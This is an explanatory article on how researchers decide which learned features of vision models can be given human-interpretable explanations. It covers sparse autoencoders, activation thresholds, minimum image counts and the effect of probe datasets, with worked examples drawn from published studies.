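# Which learned features of vision models can be given human-interpretable explanations

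## What a feature is and what it means to explain one

A vision model is a neural network that converts an image into a list of numbers. Programs that classify photographs, search image collections or trace the outlines of objects then work from those numbers instead of the pixels. Interpretability research on vision models tries to establish what each number responds to. Sometimes the answer is easy to see. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) describes a number in one model that is high for photographs of komondors, dogs with a shaggy corded coat. It also describes a number in another model that is high for both mushrooms and water towers, which have no obvious property in common. The share of a model's features reported as interpretable therefore depends on which features the researchers counted and which test they applied.

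### From an image to its representation

A ResNet-50, a convolutional network, turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 numbers by passing small filters over it in many layers and averaging the final maps over all positions. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the photograph into square patches, 196 of them if each is 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which collects information from the whole image. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every vector using the contents of all the others. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) lists configurations in which each vector holds 384 numbers in the small ViT and 768 in the base version. The final class token usually represents the whole image, and the final patch vectors represent places in it.

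This list of numbers is the representation, and each position in it is a unit (many papers write "neuron"). h(j,i) is the value of unit i on image j, so if unit 10 has the value 0.41 on image 3, then h(3,10) = 0.41. Kalibhat and colleagues scale every representation to length 1 before they compare values. For example, the representation (3, 0, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0, 0.8). After scaling, a value measures how large a unit's response is relative to the whole representation, so the same raw response becomes a smaller value on an image that also excites many other units.

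"Feature" is the wider word. It covers single units, groups of units that run high together, and directions, which are weighted mixtures of units.

### Training without labels

Many of the models in question learn from images alone. In SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the computer makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. A batch of N images becomes 2N copies, and training adjusts the network until each copy's partner is easy to pick out from the other 2N − 1. For two partners a and b the loss is

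loss(a,b) = −log [ exp(sim(z_a, z_b)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z_a, z_k)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every copy k except a itself. Here sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles), and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones. The vectors z come from a small extra network, the projection head, which Chen and colleagues throw away after training. They keep the layer before it, and that layer's output is the representation.

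DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. Both receive crops of the same image, the student also receives some smaller crops, and training moves the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are set to a slowly moving average of the student's earlier weights. Two adjustments to the teacher's output, called centring and sharpening, prevent the networks from producing the same output for every image. DINOv3, a recent successor, also uses a student and a teacher, but at a much larger scale. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of vision models on ultrasound scans, reports that DINOv3's training set contains 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts.

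A classifier trained on labelled images has one output per class, and training raises the same output for every picture labelled "komondor". SimCLR and DINO are trained without labels and have no such outputs. Kalibhat and colleagues focused on self-supervised representations because they carry "no label-bias". The SimCLR loss also does not depend on the choice of axes in the representation. The projection head first multiplies the representation by a learned matrix, so rotating every representation and adjusting the matrix to match would leave the loss unchanged. The axes of a ResNet's representation do differ from other directions, because its final values cannot be negative. A recognisable property may still line up with a single unit, but the training objective does not encourage this.

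### Probe images and polysemantic units

Researchers therefore have to look for meanings afterwards. They run a fixed collection of images, the probe dataset, through the model and record every h(j,i). Kalibhat and colleagues used the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), which measures how far the units of different networks match, uses the same 50,000 images. With 2,048 units, this gives a table of about 102 million values, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. To explain a unit, researchers pick out the strongly activating images in its column (those above an activation threshold, or the top-ranked few) and look for what they share.

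The procedure can only find what the probe dataset contains, so a unit that responds to sheet music appears inactive if none of the images shows any. Researchers commonly inspect the nine images that activate a unit most strongly, but the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out that these may reflect only one of several kinds of thing the unit responds to.

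A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. One example is a unit that responds to mushrooms and water towers, in a ResNet-50 trained with Caron and colleagues' method. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives another example, a unit that responds to cellphones and rulers. The usual explanation is superposition. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as a network representing more properties than it has units by giving each property a direction that overlaps with the others.

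### CLIP and the sparse autoencoder

Most methods in this field rely on CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible matches between an image and a text. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true matches and lowers that of the rest. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each contained more than a billion wrong matches.

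Given a photograph of a komondor, CLIP should rate "a shaggy white dog" above "a water tower". It can also compare two photographs, which gives a quick measure of whether a feature's images belong together. CLIP places images and texts in somewhat separate regions of its space, so even a good caption scores far below 1. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared people's descriptions of features with image crops and obtained similarities between 0.13 and 0.35. A description paired with the wrong feature's crops averaged 0.19.

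The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a response to superposition. It is a small network that researchers train on the representations of a finished vision model. Its encoder turns a representation h into a longer list c, and its decoder rebuilds h from c:

c = σ(W_enc(h − b)), ĥ = W_dec c + b

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and σ is a function that sets negative values to zero. In the simplest version, the loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖c‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt representation. The second penalises the total size of the entries in c, so that most of them become zero, and λ sets the balance. Another version, TopK, keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of c is an SAE feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in the original space.

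Suppose a representation has only two units, and that mushrooms point in the direction (0.8, 0.6), water towers in the direction (0.8, −0.6) and night skies in the direction (−1, 0). The first unit is 0.8 for both mushrooms and water towers, so it is polysemantic. Suppose an SAE then learns the three directions and keeps only the best match for each picture. A mushroom picture matches them with strengths 1, 0.28 and −0.8, so its code is (1, 0, 0). A water tower's code is (0, 1, 0). Each of the three properties now has its own feature, even though the representation has only two units. Real SAEs do this on a larger scale. Colin and colleagues trained one for each of six vision transformers: two trained on labelled images, the self-supervised DINOv2 and DINOv3, and the image-text models CLIP and SigLIP. For every model except the smaller of the two trained on labels, the SAE turned each patch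 vector of 768 numbers into 7,680 features, of which at most 38 are active at once.

An SAE on patch vectors gives every image a grid of values for each feature, and researchers must reduce this grid to a single h(j,i). Chiaburu and colleagues use the largest value for some of their measures, but rank images by the average over patches when choosing which images to explain. A feature that responds strongly to one small detail scores high by the maximum but low by the average.

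The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few directions, but it has no term for whether a person can make sense of those directions. Chiaburu and colleagues stress that sparsity and accurate reconstruction do not guarantee interpretability, so it has to be checked separately.

### Three claims behind the word "interpretable"

Papers use "interpretable" for at least three different findings. The first is that the images that strongly activate a feature look alike. A computer can establish this without a person, for instance by averaging the CLIP similarity over all pairs of these images. The second is that a person can name what the images share. The third, and most demanding, is that someone can use the name to predict how the feature will respond to images that weren't used to choose the name.

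How alike a feature's images look does not determine how easily people can name the feature. Close-ups of a texture may look nearly identical even though nobody has a word for it. A feature that responds to things in pairs (cherries, headlights, shoes) is easy to name, but its images would score low on most similarity measures. People can also be confident in a name that is wrong. In experiments by Colin and colleagues, volunteers described features in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, at 3.68 on average, yet independent descriptions of those features agreed less than descriptions for any of the other five models. Colin and colleagues also distinguish *what* a feature represents from *where* in an image it responds, and they tested whether people understood the latter by having them click on the location.

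The images that most strongly activate a feature can resemble each other even when the label they suggest doesn't predict how the feature responds to new images. Suppose the twenty images that most strongly activate unit 412 all show lighthouses on a rocky coast. CLIP rates them as very similar, and everyone who looks at them writes "lighthouse". But the unit responds to broad red and white bands, which occur almost only on lighthouses in the probe dataset. On new images, the label makes wrong predictions because the unit's activation is near zero for a plain grey lighthouse and high for a striped factory chimney.

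Suppose a feature responds to stripes but is explained as "lighthouse". Whether a test reveals the mistake depends on the images used. Someone relying on the explanation would correctly predict the stronger response in every trial that compares a striped lighthouse with a dog, but would be wrong in every trial that compares a plain grey lighthouse with a striped chimney. A prediction score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test images.

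*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes two SAE features that respond to the same regions of nearly identical images, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a CLIP feature for a "roaring face" that appears to detect open mouths but also depends on the eyes and nose. Self-attention mixes information across the image, so the patch where a feature activates most strongly may not be the one that caused the activation.

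How accurately a feature's response can be predicted has been found to vary with the evidence provided. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people example images for a feature of a convolutional network and had them choose which of two new images would activate it strongly. They chose correctly 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gu and colleagues gave a language model written descriptions of SAE features from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and tested it on pairs of images that were similar overall but differed sharply in the feature's response. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 74%. The difference between the two results can't be attributed to the use of words, because the judges, the models and the difficulty of the pairs also differed. But within Gu and colleagues' own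 experiment, example images led to higher accuracy than written descriptions in every setting, which suggests that the descriptions leave out some of what the images convey.

### The order of work

A study that goes from a table of values to a tested explanation usually starts with the checks that take the least work. It first sets an activation threshold, which decides how high h(j,i) must be for image j to count as strongly activating. It then requires a minimum number of strongly activating images, because two images could easily share a property by chance; Kalibhat and colleagues required more than ten. Features that fail these checks never receive a label, so any later figure for label accuracy describes only the features that remain. SAE features are also screened to remove dead features (almost never active) and dense ones (active on a large share of inputs).

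The researchers then measure coherence, which is how similar the strongly activating images are to one another, and describe the images in a word, a phrase or a sentence. Next they look at contrast images, which resemble the strongly activating ones but activate the feature only weakly. For unit 412 these would include grey lighthouses, which would rule out the label "lighthouse". Finally, they test the description on new images. Chiaburu and colleagues observe that work on vision SAEs often stops well before this test, reporting sparsity and reconstruction error without checking whether people understand the features.

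## How strong a response must be

Researchers set the activation threshold in four main ways. They apply one value to every unit of a model, take a fixed top percentage of each unit's values, take a fixed number of top-ranked images, or count anything above zero. These rules can give completely different results for the same unit.

Suppose a model has the following three units, and researchers run the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through it, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. A strong pineapple unit has the value 0.4 on the 50 pineapple photographs and 0 on everything else. A weak pineapple unit responds to the same photographs, but only at 0.1. A random unit has values between 0.01 and 0.03 that are unrelated to what the images contain. The number of strongly activating images would be:

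| Threshold | Strong pineapple unit | Weak pineapple unit | Random unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.34, for every unit | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest 0.5% of the unit's values | 250 (200 of them at zero) | 250 (200 of them at zero) | 250 |
| Top 15 images | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Above zero | 50 | 50 | 50,000 |

Only the single threshold for the whole model rejects the random unit, but it also rejects the weak pineapple unit, which is just as selective as the strong one. Counting any response above zero finds exactly the right images for both pineapple units, but only because their responses to all other images are exactly zero.

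### One value for the whole model

Kalibhat and colleagues collect the unit-length representations of all probe images in a matrix H and set

α = mean(H) + 16 × std(H)

The mean and standard deviation are computed over all entries of H, so every unit in a model has the same threshold. α depends on these two quantities because the distribution of values differs between models. The multiplier of 16 was chosen empirically.

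The squares of the values in a unit-length representation add up to 1. If k units exceed α on the same image, their squares add up to more than kα², so k must be less than 1/α². For SimCLR, α is 0.34 and 1/α² is about 8.7, so at most 8 of the 2,048 units can count as strongly active on any one image. For DINO, α is 0.14 and the limit is 51. The table gives the limit for each ResNet-50 examined (MoCo, SimSiam, SwAV and BYOL are other methods of training without labels) and the share of the squared length that a unit must supply to reach α.

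| Model | α | Most units above α on one image | Share of squared length at α |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.34 | 8 | 11.6% |
| MoCo | 0.34 | 8 | 11.6% |
| SimSiam | 0.32 | 9 | 10.2% |
| SwAV | 0.31 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Trained on labels | 0.27 | 13 | 7.3% |
| BYOL | 0.24 | 17 | 5.8% |
| DINO | 0.14 | 51 | 2.0% |

The thresholds differ because some models spread their response over many units and others concentrate it in a few. Since the 2,048 squares in each row of H add up to 1, the average square is 1/2,048 in every model. The average square also equals mean² + std², so a model with a larger mean must have a smaller standard deviation. Combining this with the published α gives a mean of about 0.008 and a standard deviation of about 0.021 for SimCLR. For DINO the mean is about 0.021 and the standard deviation about 0.007. Most of DINO's values therefore lie fairly close to the average, while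 SimCLR has many values near zero and a few large ones. Sixteen standard deviations is a much greater distance in SimCLR, and a unit there must supply almost six times as much of the squared length to count as strongly active. (The same equation implies that the rule can never give a threshold above 0.354 for 2,048 units, so SimCLR and MoCo are close to the maximum.)

Sixteen standard deviations above the mean is a very strict threshold in any model. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of values at least k standard deviations above the mean to 1/(1 + k²) for any distribution with a finite variance. For k = 16, the limit is 1 in 257. At most about 398,000 of the 102 million entries in H can therefore reach α, an average of just under 8 per image. A few DINO images could have 51 units above the threshold, but a typical one could not. If the values were normally distributed, the chance of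 one reaching α would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁸, and a table of this size would almost certainly contain none.

Any entry above α is therefore a sign of a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. The rule mostly favours units that are near zero on most images and very high on a few, as one would expect of a unit for a specific property. But the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole matrix, not for each unit, so passing the threshold doesn't by itself establish that a unit is selective. A unit that is high on every image would also pass, and Cantelli's inequality allows for seven such units.

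A unit that fails this test may still be important. On pineapple photographs, each of the two pineapple units lies almost 32 of its own standard deviations above its mean, but only the strong one reaches 0.34. The weak one may still matter to a classifier built on the representation, because training can give it a larger weight.

Because the responses to an image are scaled to length 1, whether it counts also depends on what else is in the picture. If the other units together have length 8, a raw response of 3 to a mushroom becomes 3/√73, or 0.35, which is above SimCLR's threshold. In a busier scene where the others have length 10, it becomes 0.29 and the image no longer counts. A high α did not guarantee an explanation. Kalibhat and colleagues found DINO units that exceeded the threshold on images as different as rockets and morel mushrooms.

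### A fixed share of each unit's values

One way to treat weak and strong units alike is to give each its own threshold. Network Dissection is a method for matching the units of convolutional networks to properties that people have labelled in images. As Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe it, the method keeps a unit's whole map of values over the image instead of averaging it. For each unit k they choose the threshold T_k so that

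P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

where a_k is the unit's value at a position, taken over all positions in all images. They enlarge the map to the size of the labels, mark the regions above T_k, and compare these with regions labelled as colours, textures, materials, parts, objects or scenes.

The 0.5% is a share of positions, not images. A unit with a 7-by-7 map has 2.45 million values across 50,000 images, and 12,250 of them exceed the threshold. These may come from as few as 250 images, if the unit responds to whole scenes, or as many as 12,250, if it responds to one small detail in each.

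Multiplying all of a unit's values by the same positive number does not change which positions the rule selects, so the size of a unit's response no longer matters. The rule also selects the same total area for every unit, which makes units and networks easier to compare. The drawback is that the rule cannot reject any unit whose values vary. It selects 0.5% of positions even for a random unit, and only the later comparison with the labelled regions can show that the unit is random.

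Marking a fixed 0.5% of positions also suits some properties better than others. If sky covers 10% of all positions, the marked regions of a perfect sky unit cover at most 5% of the sky. If lighthouses cover 0.01%, at least 98% of a perfect lighthouse unit's marked area contains no lighthouse. If a unit is zero at more than 99.5% of positions, as many SAE features are, the rule fails because the highest 0.5% of the unit's values includes zeros.

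Zhou and colleagues tested how far the results depend on this choice by varying the share from 0.25% to 4% for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early network they had trained to recognise places. Below 0.5%, they identified fewer objects because the smaller marked regions missed some. With a larger share or no threshold, more units matched general properties such as colours, textures and large regions. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at looser thresholds both best matched the colour brown. They kept the tight threshold because it brings out what distinguishes one unit from another.

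This is a reasonable choice, but a count of "object detectors" then depends partly on the threshold. Both labels for the painting unit are correct about some of its responses, because it responds to brown things in general and most strongly to paintings.

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) tested whether region size explains the shift from objects to colours. A looser threshold marks larger regions, which might overlap better with labels that cover large areas. In 100 randomly chosen units, using shares from 0.5% to 50%, colours again gained from wider ranges and objects from narrower ones. Size alone could not explain these opposite trends, because colour and object regions in the dataset had similar average areas. Ranges of equal size also produced a different mix of labels at the bottom of the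 activation scale than at the top. La Rosa and colleagues concluded that units respond to different things at different levels of activation.

### The top-ranked images

Many methods take the k images with the highest values instead of setting a threshold. MILAN, which trains a network to describe a unit's strongly activating images, uses 15. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to find words for units, uses 100 in one of its versions. Every unit gets a list of the same length, whatever the scale of its values, and a person can look through it in a minute.

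The activation threshold is in effect the value of the last image on the list. That value might be close to the unit's maximum or barely above its average, and a reader can't tell which from the pictures alone. The list also always contains k images, even for a feature that means nothing. Fifteen photographs that rank highest by chance may well have something in common, such as an outdoor setting, and a person asked to name what they share will probably find an answer. Showing the activation values beside the pictures removes some of this uncertainty.

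The choice of k also matters. The top 15 images of the pineapple units all show pineapples, but a list of 100 would have to include 50 photographs of other things. Conversely, if a unit responds to all dogs but slightly more strongly to one breed, that breed may fill its top 15.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, give a mathematical reason why knowing what activates a unit most strongly is little help in predicting its other responses. They study feature visualizations, artificial images that a computer adjusts until they activate a unit as strongly as possible. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest values, f_max and f_min, and which inputs produce them. Guessing the midpoint for every other image is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method using the same information can guarantee a smaller error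 for neural networks in general, because for any unit there is another possible unit with the same extremes on which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range. They also prove that no such method can guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's value will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show that top images are useless. Trained units may behave far more regularly than the theorem requires, and the 92% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues obtained with example photographs suggests that they often do. But researchers have to check for this regularity by measuring weaker responses.

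### Any value above zero

For SAE features, researchers often count every value above zero as active. Most values are exactly zero, so researchers don't have to choose a threshold, and only features above zero contribute to the rebuilt representation. The same rule would be almost useless for the final units of a ResNet-50, because each unit's value is an average over 49 positions whose values cannot be negative, so it is zero only if all 49 are.

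How strict the rule is depends on the SAE. In most of the SAEs of Colin and colleagues, at most 38 of 7,680 features are active on a patch, so the average feature is active on no more than 0.49% of patches. Network Dissection uses almost the same share but applies it to every unit, whereas an individual SAE feature may be active far more or far less often than the average.

The rule is much looser for whole images. An image with 196 patches can have up to 196 × 38 = 7,448 active entries. If an image counts as activating a feature whenever at least one patch is above zero, a single photograph could in principle activate most of the 7,680 features, though neighbouring patches probably activate many of the same ones.

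Counting every response above zero as active keeps the whole range of a feature's responses, but it treats a value of 0.01 like a value of 10. Suppose a feature is active on 3,000 images, and the 50 with the highest values all show pineapples. The other 2,950 might show yellow, spiky things, something unrelated, or nothing in particular.

### What weaker activations mean

La Rosa and colleagues examined all of a unit's non-zero values, using a clustering algorithm to divide them into five ranges from weakest to strongest. For each range, their method searches for the combination of up to three labels, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, whose regions best match the places where the unit's value falls in that range. An exhaustive search would be slow, so they developed a shortcut that reduced the number of combinations to check per unit from about 39,700 to 129.

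La Rosa and colleagues applied the method mainly to the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. The labels for the weakest activation range were mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few lists recurred across units. When they ran the method on untrained networks, every range received such labels. They therefore treat these labels as defaults that appear when activations have no particular meaning, and call the ranges that receive them unspecialised. Among 128 randomly chosen units, 93% of the weakest ranges were unspecialised, compared with 37% of the second-weakest, 1% of the middle ranges and none of the two strongest. Yet the overlap between labels and marked regions was highest in the weakest range, averaging 0.27, compared with 0.09 in the strongest, so a high overlap did not indicate a meaningful label.

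If SAE features behave the same way, a threshold of zero adds many uninformative images. This is uncertain because La Rosa and colleagues studied ordinary units, and SAE training already removes many small values, so those that remain may be more informative.

They also examined a layer of DenseNet-161 whose values can be negative. In that layer, the values nearest zero fell in the middle range, and 95% of the middle ranges were unspecialised, compared with only 5% of the most negative ranges. Strongly negative values can therefore have a recognisable meaning too, but none of the four thresholds would detect it because they all select only high or positive values.

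Between the weakest and strongest responses, many units showed what La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialisation. Lower values matched general things such as buildings or sky, and higher values matched more specific objects, often surrounded by the regions with lower values. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings, but another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Earlier research had found that 31% of units were polysemantic when judged by their highest activations, while La Rosa and colleagues found about 85% across the full range. The increase is partly due to their stricter definition, which counted a unit as polysemantic unless its labels for all five ranges were related. They warn that this judgement is subjective.

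Whether weaker responses deserve an explanation also depends on whether the network makes use of them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded the effect I(x) on the network's accuracy and loss for each image x. They then calculated how much of the total effect came from the images that activated the unit most:

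TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top share β of images / Σ |I(x)| over all images

Averaged over all units, the top 15 of 50,000 images accounted for 0.258% of the effect and the top 100 for 1.522%. The top 10% accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%. A top-15 image therefore has about nine times the effect of an average image, but 15 images are too few to make up much of the total. Part of the effect on ordinary images may come from the method, which sets a unit to zero. If the unit is normally above zero, later layers have adapted to its usual level, and zeroing it removes that level along with any information about the image.

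Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of properties, which they fit to its values on all images in a training portion of the probe dataset:

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁|x) + w₂ P(c₂|x) + …

Here P(c|x) is the probability that property c is present in image x, taken from existing labels or estimated by SigLIP, and a description contains at most ten properties. For unit 136 in the last block of the ResNet-50, the properties with the largest weights were snowmobile, ski and sled. The unit activated most strongly on images of snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responded to dogs and similar animals. Methods that used only the most strongly activating images missed the dogs. Sleds may connect the two, but someone given the label "snow" would have no reason to expect the unit to respond to a dog on a lawn. Unit 140 was more consistent, responding to different kinds of birds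 at different activation levels.

Oikarinen and Weng scored descriptions by using them to predict a unit's values on 10,000 new images and correlating the predictions with the true values. For the ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.09 for MILAN, 0.12 for Network Dissection, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.38 for weighted sums based on SigLIP. The comparison favours the weighted sums because they can include several properties and were fitted to the whole range of values, whereas the other methods give one description aimed at the strongest responses. It does not show that a label such as "snow" is wrong for images above a high threshold. Labels from Kalibhat and colleagues' method apply to at most 1 in 257 of a model's values, so a fair test of them would use images above α. Over the full range, even the weighted sums leave most of the variation in a unit's values unexplained, since a correlation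 of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14% of it.

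## How many images must show the response

A unit can exceed its activation threshold on thousands of images or on only one. Kalibhat and colleagues consider a unit for explanation only if more than 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images exceed α, their single threshold for the whole model. The minimum of eleven images is only 0.022% of the dataset, but they don't expect to find shared properties that are "meaningful and generalizable" with fewer.

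### Why one or two images are too few

A photograph of a komondor on a lawn also shows an animal, something white, something shaggy, grass and daylight. Any of these could explain why a unit responds to the photograph. Each further image that the unit responds to rules out the properties missing from that image.

Suppose a person might name any of 1,000 properties, each present in 10% of photographs independently of the others. Two photographs picked at random share 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 of these properties on average, three share 1, and eleven share 0.00000001. Someone who sees only two images will therefore usually find a label even for a meaningless unit, but eleven images are very unlikely to share one of these properties by chance.

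Chance is harder to rule out when the property is common. If half of all photographs show an outdoor scene, the probability that eleven random ones all do is 1 in 2,048. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so if every unit's strongly activating images were random, about one unit would be labeled "outdoors" by chance. Researchers can guard against this by checking how common the property is in the whole probe dataset.

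### How many units pass

Kalibhat and colleagues applied the rule to seven ResNet-50 models. The unit counts below are their percentages converted to units out of 2,048.

| Model | Share of units that pass | Approximate number of units |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 25.63% | 525 |
| SimCLR | 21.92% | 449 |
| MoCo | 17.70% | 362 |
| DINO | 16.66% | 341 |
| SimSiam | 8.00% | 164 |
| SwAV | 6.00% | 123 |
| Trained on labels | 0.68% | 14 |

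(The caption of the published table gives the minimum as "at least 10" images, while the table itself and the main text require more than 10. The difference matters only for units with exactly ten.)

According to the paper's abstract, individual features can explain "less than 20%" of the representation. This is true of the average over the seven models, 13.8%, but BYOL and SimCLR are above 20%. "Can explain" also overstates the result of this test. A unit passes if enough images activate it strongly, whether or not those images have anything in common, so passing means only that the unit may be explainable. For example, the DINO unit for rockets and morel mushrooms passes.

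Failing the test doesn't prove a unit is meaningless either, since the weak pineapple unit would fail. Kalibhat and colleagues report that the remaining units, including those that would pass with a lower α, do not activate on similar images. They support this with selected examples rather than a measurement over all the failed units.

The pass rate depends on how many units have at least eleven values far above their model's average, so α alone does not predict it. BYOL has a lower threshold than the model trained on labels (0.24 against 0.27) and 37 times as many passing units, but DINO has the lowest threshold and ranks only fourth by pass rate.

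The 14 units counted in the model trained on labels are not necessarily the only ones with a recognisable meaning. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which mainly studies networks trained on labels, reports that its descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. That figure comes from judging descriptions, while the 0.68% comes from counting extreme values. Neither figure measures whether people understand self-supervised units better than supervised ones. Testing that requires an experiment with people.

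### What a given number of images can establish

Suppose that every one of a unit's n strongly activating images shows a pineapple. Let p be the share of pineapples among all the images, including new ones, that would activate the unit this strongly. If the n images are an independent sample, the probability that all of them show a pineapple is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

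p = 0.05^(1/n)

For ten images the bound is 74%, so as many as a quarter of the unit's strong responses could still be to something else. Eleven images, the fewest that pass the rule, give a bound of 76%. If one of the eleven shows something other than a pineapple, the bound drops to 64%.

This calculation assumes that someone proposed "pineapple" before looking at the images. In practice, people and programs choose a label because it fits the images. With M candidate labels, there are M opportunities for a coincidence, so a cautious correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05/M. The last column of the table applies this correction to a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the size that *CLIP-Dissect* uses in most of its experiments.

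| Images, all showing the property | Lower bound, label fixed in advance | Lower bound, label chosen from 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 1% |
| 10 | 74% | 28% |
| 11 | 76% | 31% |
| 20 | 86% | 52% |
| 50 | 94% | 77% |

The correction is probably too severe, because many of the 20,000 words are near-synonyms or obviously unsuitable. But it explains why a label that fits eleven images perfectly still needs testing on others.

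Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same correction in a more general result. They consider several scores for how well a label fits a unit, including precision, the share of strongly activating images that show the property. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured precision of every candidate label is within

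r = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

of its true value. At 95% confidence, an error of at most 10 percentage points requires 185 strongly activating images for a single label fixed in advance and 680 for a choice among 20,000. Here n is the number of images that activate the unit, not the size of the probe dataset. If only eleven of 50,000 images exceed the threshold, the other 49,989 do nothing to make the precision more certain.

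Suppose a unit exceeds α on 500 images and researchers look at the ten with the highest values. These ten are not an independent sample of the 500, because the researchers chose them for their high values. A random draw from the 500 would avoid this problem. Near-duplicates also weaken the evidence, since five photographs of the same dog in the same garden provide little more information than one.

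Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how the number of images affects whether a unit is judged interpretable. They gave GPT-5.4 a unit's top 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 images, with maps of where the unit responded, and asked whether a single visual feature explained the response in all of them. The share of units that GPT-5.4 judged to respond to a single feature fell as the number of images rose, and began to level off at around 20. Studies that show a judge five images per unit will therefore tend to report more interpretable units than studies that show 20, even for the same vision model.

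Part of this decline is expected because the question asks whether all the images share a property. If 95% of a unit's strongly activating images show the same property, two random ones both show it 90% of the time, but 20 all show it only 36% of the time, and 50 only 8%. The levelling off suggests that GPT-5.4 passed units despite some exceptions or that the units still passing at 20 images were very consistent. The number of images had less effect on comparisons between groups of units. Dravid and colleagues compared units whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models with units whose patterns do not, and the gap between the two groups stayed about the same for every number of images.

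### The size of the probe dataset

The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so a unit that responds strongly to a fifth of one class, and to nothing else, has ten strongly activating images and fails by one image. This is partly luck. If the unit has a one-in-five chance of responding strongly to any image of that class, it would reach the required eleven images and pass on about 42% of fresh validation sets of the same size. A unit that responds only to something that appears in eight of the 50,000 images cannot pass, however reliably it responds.

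A fixed minimum also becomes stricter as the probe dataset shrinks. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, the unit that just failed would have about 20 strongly activating images and pass easily. With ten images per class, even a unit that responded to every komondor and nothing else would fail. The share of units that pass is therefore comparable between two studies only if their probe datasets are similar in size and mix of images.

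*Network Dissection* (2017) also sets a minimum, but it applies to the labels. Its collection of labelled images, Broden, includes only labels with at least ten image samples. A unit can still receive a label if few images activate it.

Yan and colleagues tested how much labels depend on which images are in the probe dataset. They drew a new dataset of the same size from the original at random, with replacement, so some images appeared more than once and about 37% not at all. They then relabelled the units, and repeated the process many times (100 in their main experiment). With CLIP-Dissect, a unit's most frequent label appeared in 67% of the runs on average for a ResNet-50 and 51% for a vision transformer. With Network Dissection, the averages were 79% for the ResNet-50 and 91% for the vision transformer, but only 28% for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network.

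Some of these changes may be harmless, such as a switch between near-synonyms. A stable label can also be wrong, because every new dataset contains only images from the original one. Yan and colleagues also ran CLIP-Dissect with between 100 and 50,000 probe images. One unit's label varied between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and they judged from such examples that labels became more accurate with more images.

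### What the probe dataset contains

More images of the same kind cannot make up for missing kinds of images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection to a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Of the 123 units that strongly matched a label both times, 60 received very different labels according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Others changed less, for example from "plant" to "potted plant".

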